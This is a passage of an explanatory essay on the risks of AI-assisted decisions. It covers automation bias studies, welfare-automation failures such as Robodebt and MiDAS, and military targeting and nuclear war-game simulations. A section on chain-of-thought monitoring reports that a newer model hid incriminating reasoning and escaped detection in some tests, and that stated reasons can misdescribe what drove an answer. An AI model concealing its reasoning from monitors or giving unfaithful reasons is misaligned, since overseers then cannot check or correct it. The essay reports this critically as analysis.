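In the newer experiments, language models give reasons in ordinary prose. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in a series of advertisements were reasonable. Everyone received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that exactly 75% of the advice was right. Some participants also got a written explanation, and some saw separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

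| Added to the overall advice | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Both additions made people agree with the AI more often when it was right, and neither made them better at catching its mistakes. The small fall in overriding after explanations could be chance, while the larger one after separate verdicts was statistically significant. Accuracy still improved with explanations, because greater agreement pays off when the advice is usually right. If p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, the change in accuracy is:

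Change = p × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − p) × (fall in overriding wrong advice)

For explanations, with p at 0.75, that is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 percentage points. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the separate verdicts would start to do harm once the advice was right in fewer than about 55% of cases, and explanations would do so below about 33%. These thresholds are rough, since people might grow warier of a poor adviser. On questions where someone has planted wrong answers, however, p is zero, so more agreement can only make things worse.

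The separate verdicts also gave people a false sense of confirmation. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdicts on the photographs and the technical details agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions.

In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when it came with explanations, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

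Sources may work better than explanations. According to *Is That Clear? (2026)*, a paper on clarifying questions, Kim and colleagues found that explanations could increase reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. This fits the maze experiments if a source gives the reader something quick to check. But sources can also fail, as they did for the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers after reading passages that seemed supportive. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so a reader who is satisfied too early may never ask the question that would have exposed the error.

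### Why a chatbot's stated reasons may not be the real ones

If an official asks a chatbot why it flagged a claimant, it may answer that her bank statement for March is missing. The official can check this, but confirming it doesn't show that the missing statement caused the flag, because other claimants may have the same gap in their files without having been flagged.

A language model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, one probable word after another. A missing document is a common reason for suspicion, so the model is likely to give that reason. The procedure does not guarantee that this reason describes the calculation behind the earlier answer, which may have depended on the claimant's neighbourhood.

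Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, but so can the claimant's file and the system prompt, even if they don't appear in the reasoning. Bokov and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a chain of thought can rationalise a decision after the fact and leave out the information that drove it.

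Developers still find this text useful for spotting misbehaviour, since even an incomplete record can contain evidence of a problem. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile", according to the technology site Gizmodo. Newer evidence also suggests that it is fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it escaped detection.

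Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do under pressure but are weak evidence of how often it would try to avoid detection in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results are the company's own. If the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning reveals less, although a real improvement in behaviour would produce the same figures.

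The design of future models may make their reasoning even harder to read. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more calculation before it writes anything. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until people could no longer read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

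OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One simple method is to ignore the stated reasons and compare answers. An auditor can submit the same file many times, change only the claimant's address, and count how often the file is flagged at each address. If the count changes with the address, the address affects the result, even if the chatbot gave bank statements as its reason. But the auditor must already suspect the address, have access to the system, and do enough runs to rule out chance. An official who handles one file at a time has none of these advantages, and each wrong flag looks like an isolated case.

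## How one faulty system can harm many people: cases from public administration

Government agencies apply the same criteria to everyone who claims a benefit, because two people in the same position should get the same answer. But this means a fault in the criteria, or in the software that applies them, affects everyone whose circumstances trigger it.

### When ten offices share one model

Suppose that eligible people each apply to ten offices for ten kinds of support, and every office wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the offices make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on one model that judges the person the same way each time, the chance is 5%.

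| | Ten independent offices | Ten offices with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one | about 40,100 | 5,000 |
| People with ten | practically none | 5,000 |

The offices make the same number of mistakes whether they decide independently or all use one model, but the mistakes fall on different people. Nearly everyone still gets at least seven of the ten kinds of support when the offices decide independently, while 5,000 people get none when they all use one model.

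Real offices fall somewhere between making fully independent errors and making identical ones. Officials who learned from the same manual make some of the same mistakes, so assuming full independence makes administration before computers look better than it was. But even partly shared errors can do serious harm. If half of each office's errors have a common cause, such as a wrong entry in a register that all ten consult, all ten will still refuse the same roughly 2,500 people.

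Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is a moral problem only in special circumstances, such as when the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, shut one person out in many places. Bommasani and colleagues call this pattern outcome homogenization. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), they found that sharing training data reliably made it worse, while sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results.

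A shared system can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the second firm may have to take that ranking's second choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it often gets its first choice, which under the proof's assumptions is better on average. When the shared algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own judgement, the loss from sharing a ranking outweighs the gain in accuracy. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop.

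The result shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem serious.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however many algorithms the firms use, and a shared algorithm changes only which ten. They concede that the number would change if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but consider this unrealistic for jobs because it assumes that more algorithms would mean more jobs.

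For many benefits, an agency must pay everyone who meets the criteria, so wrongly refusing one claimant doesn't free a place for another. The defence therefore applies to a waiting list for council flats but not to unemployment pay. Independent judgements also have a drawback here. If each of the ten offices wrongly approved 5% of ineligible applicants, about 40% of those applicants would get at least one payment they weren't entitled to. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes trace back to one ranking, though this helps only if someone is willing to check.

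### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Software compared the annual income in tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. When the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

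For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which the software would divide by 26 to get A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The software would then calculate that she was entitled to only A$200 a fortnight and owed A$5,200 (13 × A$400), although she actually owed nothing.

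Averaging works for people whose earnings stay about the same all year, but the earnings of many people on benefits vary. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

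The scheme also moved the burden of proof from the agency to the individual, who had to find payslips to show what they had earned in a given fortnight, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The markers on vulnerable people's files that should have exempted them or got them more help often lapsed.

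*Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a Royal Commission, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

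Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. That month, in a case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced to zero all debts that relied even in part on averaging. The tribunal decisions had corrected individual debts but left the method in use, so other people continued to receive debts calculated in the same faulty way.

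### MiDAS in Michigan

The US state of Michigan made the same averaging error with unemployment benefits and treated the resulting mismatches as signs of fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors thought it might have overlooked millions in overpayments. The agency hired private firms to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and launched it for claimants in October 2013.

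A 2018 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the plaintiffs' account of how the MiDAS system worked. The system spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who earned $2,600 in the first four weeks and was then laid off appeared to earn $200 a week throughout, although they had truthfully reported no income for the last nine weeks.

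After a mismatch, the software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, usually to the claimant's online account. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Answering yes, or failing to answer within ten days, led to a finding of fraud. Because the software searched six years of past claims, many questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much owed $5,000. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund.

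The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. According to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total.

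Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't meant to defraud anyone. The software could calculate a difference between two income figures but couldn't establish intent, and the agency treated an unanswered form as evidence of it.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In a 2017 court agreement, it committed to keeping the reforms it had made since then, including review by trained staff. It refunded more than $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to another Associated Press report (2017). The refunds came after people had lost homes and gone bankrupt. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people qualified, because the state's Supreme Court had excluded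 anyone whose money the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015.

Holding individual officials liable proved harder. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court found two supervisors immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, because the four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the Constitution.

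### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office ran a risk classification model on applications for childcare benefit, which reimburses part of what working parents pay for care. The model was trained on past applications, labelled correct or incorrect, to estimate the risk that a new one contained errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

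The model used whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship as an input. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because that information was not needed to assess the risk. Such a model can also reinforce its own pattern. If officials examine more applications from non-Dutch parents, they will find more errors there, even if errors are equally common among Dutch parents, and those findings may then be used to train the next version.

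High scores combined with other practices at the tax authority to ruin families. One team pursued suspected fraud at childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents because of the agency they used. Officials also read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €9,000 but couldn't document a €300 contribution of her own might have to repay the full €9,000. They often classed parents with large debts as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

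The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and its compensation programme has since recognised many more. Some owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and journalists, a lawyer and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

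The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. Each could have corrected the others, but all had accepted the same harsh approach to fraud, and an appeal offers little protection if the judge applies the same mistaken rule as the official.

### Policy failures or AI failures?

Only the Dutch model learned from data. Robodebt used arithmetic, and MiDAS used logic trees, which are sequences of fixed tests that programmers write. Neither was AI in the sense that a large language model is, so these cases may not be relevant to AI at all.

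Much of the harm came from decisions by people. Officials chose to average incomes, and lawmakers set the fourfold penalty. Rachael Kohl, a law professor at Wayne State University, traces MiDAS to a fear of fraud that exists in every public benefit programme. In her preface to the Robodebt report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" and says she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest. A more advanced model with the same instructions would probably have raised the same false debts.

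Michigan's figures suggest that policy was a large part of the problem but not all of it. Investigators worked under the same rules as the computer, and the state had to reverse 44% of the findings they handled, compared with 85% of the computer's own findings. The gap doesn't measure what the investigators contributed, since the cases that reached them may have differed from the start.

Automation also reduced the work needed to accuse people of fraud. Over about 22 months, the Michigan computer on its own produced 40,195 fraud findings that people didn't appeal, or some 1,800 a month. If officials had had to sign that many letters, someone would have had to read the files first, and some readers would have noticed that a claimant had been out of work in the weeks in question. Once the software could send letters without that review, the checking was left to claimants, who had the least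 time and the fewest records.

These cases therefore support the warning about error at scale, although they provide little evidence of how often modern AI errs. They also suggest that opacity would make such errors harder to detect and challenge. A legal centre could redo the Robodebt calculation on paper and show a tribunal where it went wrong, but a Dutch parent with a high risk score had nothing to recalculate. The use of nationality became known only when a regulator with access to the system investigated it.

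### Language models in government work

Governments have since begun to use language models for reading and writing tasks. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica examined the code and its results in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The tool used a language model to judge whether the department could do without each contract, but gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of the text. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

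The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations, and the department said its staff had reviewed the contracts. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to simply do what his code recommended.

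Another case involving Australian welfare arose in 2025, when the government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a judge in the Amato case, which had helped to end Robodebt. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

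No claimant is known to have lost money because of those invented sources. Rudge caught them because he knew the literature well enough to recognise a title that couldn't be real, and because the report was public. An internal briefing note with the same errors might never reach anyone who could spot them.

An agency may still miss errors like these if it asks a second company's model to check for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often converge on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is.

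*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems picked the same wrong option. In one, six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed no surgery. The test used unusual cases meant to expose weaknesses, so the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The agreement on particular wrong answers is more worrying, because someone checking one system's answer against another's could easily mistake it for confirmation.

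Language models could also make the damage harder to undo. Australia could cancel the Robodebt debts together because they all depended on the same calculation, and Michigan could list every case that MiDAS had decided. In the *ClinEdge* tests, the same case sometimes got a different answer on a different date. If an agency found such a fault in its chatbot, it might not be able to identify the affected claimants by rerunning their cases. Unless the agency had kept the original answers and the instructions used to produce them, it would have to reopen every file.

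## Military and nuclear decisions, where an error cannot be undone

Australia cancelled its false debts and Michigan refunded its penalties because tribunals, journalists and lawyers had years to find the faults. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, and an officer judging a warning may have only minutes.

For decisions like these, a system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A better one is:

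Expected loss = probability of the error × loss if it happens

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system that helps run a country's military hospitals makes mistakes that kill 100 patients a year. Another system screens missile warnings, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its mistake starts a nuclear war and kills 50 million people. The expected loss from the second system is 5,000 deaths a year, fifty times that of the first, although in almost every year it does no harm. If the armed forces installed a newer model in both systems that halved the hospital deaths but raised the yearly chance of an accidental war to 2 in 10,000, it would look like an improvement on nearly any test, even though it would save 50 lives a year in the hospitals and add 5,000 expected deaths a year from war.

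Forty years without an accidental war would not reveal the difference, because that record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly risk as high as about 7%. Any figure for the real risk is therefore largely a guess. The calculation can show which errors deserve the most attention, but not how likely they are.

Waiting can also be an irreversible mistake if the attack is real. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from failing to act on a real one. Acting makes sense only if the probability that the alarm is real is higher than F / (F + M).

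Suppose, again with invented numbers, that launching nuclear missiles on a false alarm would kill 50 million people, while waiting during a real attack would lead to 5 million more deaths than launching at once. On these numbers, leaders should launch only if they are at least 91% sure the attack is real. For an air-defence battery protecting an airfield, shooting down a friendly plane might kill two people and letting a missile through might kill 20, so a 9% chance that the target is a missile would be enough to justify firing.

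### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the satellite warning system. Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command. He judged it to be a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

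Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would only invite retaliation. He also knew that Oko was new, he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. All of these reasons came from outside the system's output. If the same fault had produced 500 false launches, he would have lost the first reason. Petrov didn't command any missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm too, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

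Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews had less reason to doubt their equipment and less time to do so. Within two weeks, their Patriot batteries, which can shoot down both missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. FlightGlobal reports that an American F-16 also fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it. According to a report in The Times, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether it was an Iraqi missile.

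The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. The board said a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but Iraq launched few missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives the board's figures for the first 30 days of the war: nine missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties.

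With so many friendly planes in the air, even a small error rate makes most alarms false. If a battery's software mistook one sortie in 200 for a missile (an invented rate) and caught all nine real attacks, it would raise about 205 false alarms and nine true ones. Only about 4% of alarms would be real, too few to justify firing even by the 9% standard above. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there was bound to be American or British.

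Automation was one of several causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The think tank CNAS (2017) calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Brookings gives automation more of the blame for the loss of the Tornado. It says automation was probably enough to cause that loss, although other systems might have prevented it had they worked. Commanders afterwards barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to *Fact*, a National Interest article on the losses.

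### Does knowing about AI help?

Petrov's doubts came partly from knowing how new his system was. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

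People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The share rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

These percentages measure reliance, not automation bias, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The fall to 16% could mean that experienced people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. The group at the top of the scale is also very small, since only 25 participants answered both test questions about AI correctly.

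In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished between good and bad AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed and the comparison group in 9.0%, but those trials include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

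Military training may explain the gap, but this comparison can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% correct against 52% for the public, which is little better than chance. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilians. Also, no lives depended on whether participants identified the planes correctly.

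Cadets did no better than civilians at accepting good advice from the AI. They rejected correct recommendations 229 times and followed wrong ones 20 times. In a real air-defence unit, some of those 229 rejections would have meant firing on a friendly plane that the AI had identified correctly.

Participants also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong regardless of the description, though test results should be more informative in a real army.

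### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in the position of the leaders who receive such warnings. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time in simulations. In each one, a single model ran all eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack.

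All five models escalated, sometimes abruptly, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the later training on human feedback chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. That version was not sold as a chatbot, but the gap suggests that a model's restraint can depend heavily on its developer's later training.

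Newer models resorted to nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

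| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. In 95% of the games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as raising alert levels, but that doesn't mean they used the weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

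The models' behaviour in these games may not match how they would act in a real crisis. They played leaders in crises that a researcher had designed to be tense, and a model that writes "launch" in a war game may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Payne's results also depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably shaped the models' behaviour and that their results are not strong evidence of how such systems would act in general.

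So the rates in the table don't predict what a model would do in a real crisis. But they are a reason not to assume it would be cautious, since real crises have deadlines too. Rivera and colleagues also expect armed forces to give a model goals and historical background much as the researchers did. Neither simulation shows that a model is more reckless than a person in the same position. However, Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found older language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

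A government is more likely to use a language model as an adviser than to give it launch authority. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who have more information than they can read may still carry out the model's proposals with little thought.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already use AI to help select targets, and they have good reasons to. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified targets using the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues report that they matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. Software also doesn't tire, and it can be right when a crew under stress is wrong. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and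 colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to generate targeting recommendations. People dispute how closely officers checked these recommendations. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to approve a strike on a person whom Lavender had flagged. Kahn and colleagues consider that allegation probably incorrect, based on a later Washington Post investigation. They say that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

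If they are right, a human made the central decision, but made it about many people at once. Suppose commanders accept names that are 90% likely to be correct (an invented figure). A list of 1,000 names will contain about 100 people whom the system has wrongly identified. Even an officer who spends an hour on each name will remove them only if the files contain something that contradicts the system.

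In the best-documented case from Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base's compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

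The military used Maven in the campaign. Military Times says the system used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications, and cites a Washington Post report that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In late March they were still waiting for an official explanation.

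The fullest account of what caused the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. The officials also blamed a tight schedule and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were at fault, not AI.

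The available evidence does not show that an AI system chose the school. A slower process without AI might still have hit the school, because the database would have contained the same error. But the officials' account suggests that speed removed a chance to catch the mistake. Recent satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances, which a person with time to look could have seen. A Patriot crew has to decide within a minute because the missile may be real, but a building stays in place, so taking another day to check it would usually do little harm.

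### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (readout, The American Presidency Project). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He also said that neither had been about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

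The statement still marked a change in China's position. Earlier that year, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control. GZERO Media reported that China did not sign, and that the White House had previously said China refused to make such a commitment.

Biden left office in January 2025. His agreement with Xi was a political statement, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind their successors, and it is unclear whether it still guides either government. The readout's sentence on nuclear weapons also gives neither side a way to check what the other has built into its command systems.

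That sentence also doesn't mention the warnings and advice on which a leader would base the decision. A broader declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses this gap more directly by urging states to train personnel against automation bias. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes an American position that was also broader than the joint statement, because it called for a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. A president who ordered a launch because of a single unchecked AI-generated warning would satisfy the wording agreed with Xi, but arguably not the American position.

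## How owners and governments can tilt what a chatbot says

Most of the errors in the welfare and military cases were accidents or the result of bad policy. But a chatbot's owner can tilt its answers on purpose, at several points from the start of training to the final answer, and a government can press the owner to do it.

### Five means of control

Suppose the owner of a chatbot company wants a pension reform to fail. The table lists the means available, with rough estimates of how quickly each takes effect.

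| Means | Who can use it | Speed | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | The developer | Months, since it takes a new model | Very little, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Later training on preferred answers | The developer, or anyone who retrains a model they can download | Days to weeks | Only the changed answers |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business that builds on its model | Minutes | The text, if someone publishes or leaks it |
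| Filters | Whoever runs the service | Minutes to days | A refusal, but rarely the rule behind it |
| Choice of sources when answering | Whoever runs the search, and to some extent anyone whose pages it finds | Minutes to hours | The cited sources, but not the ones left out |

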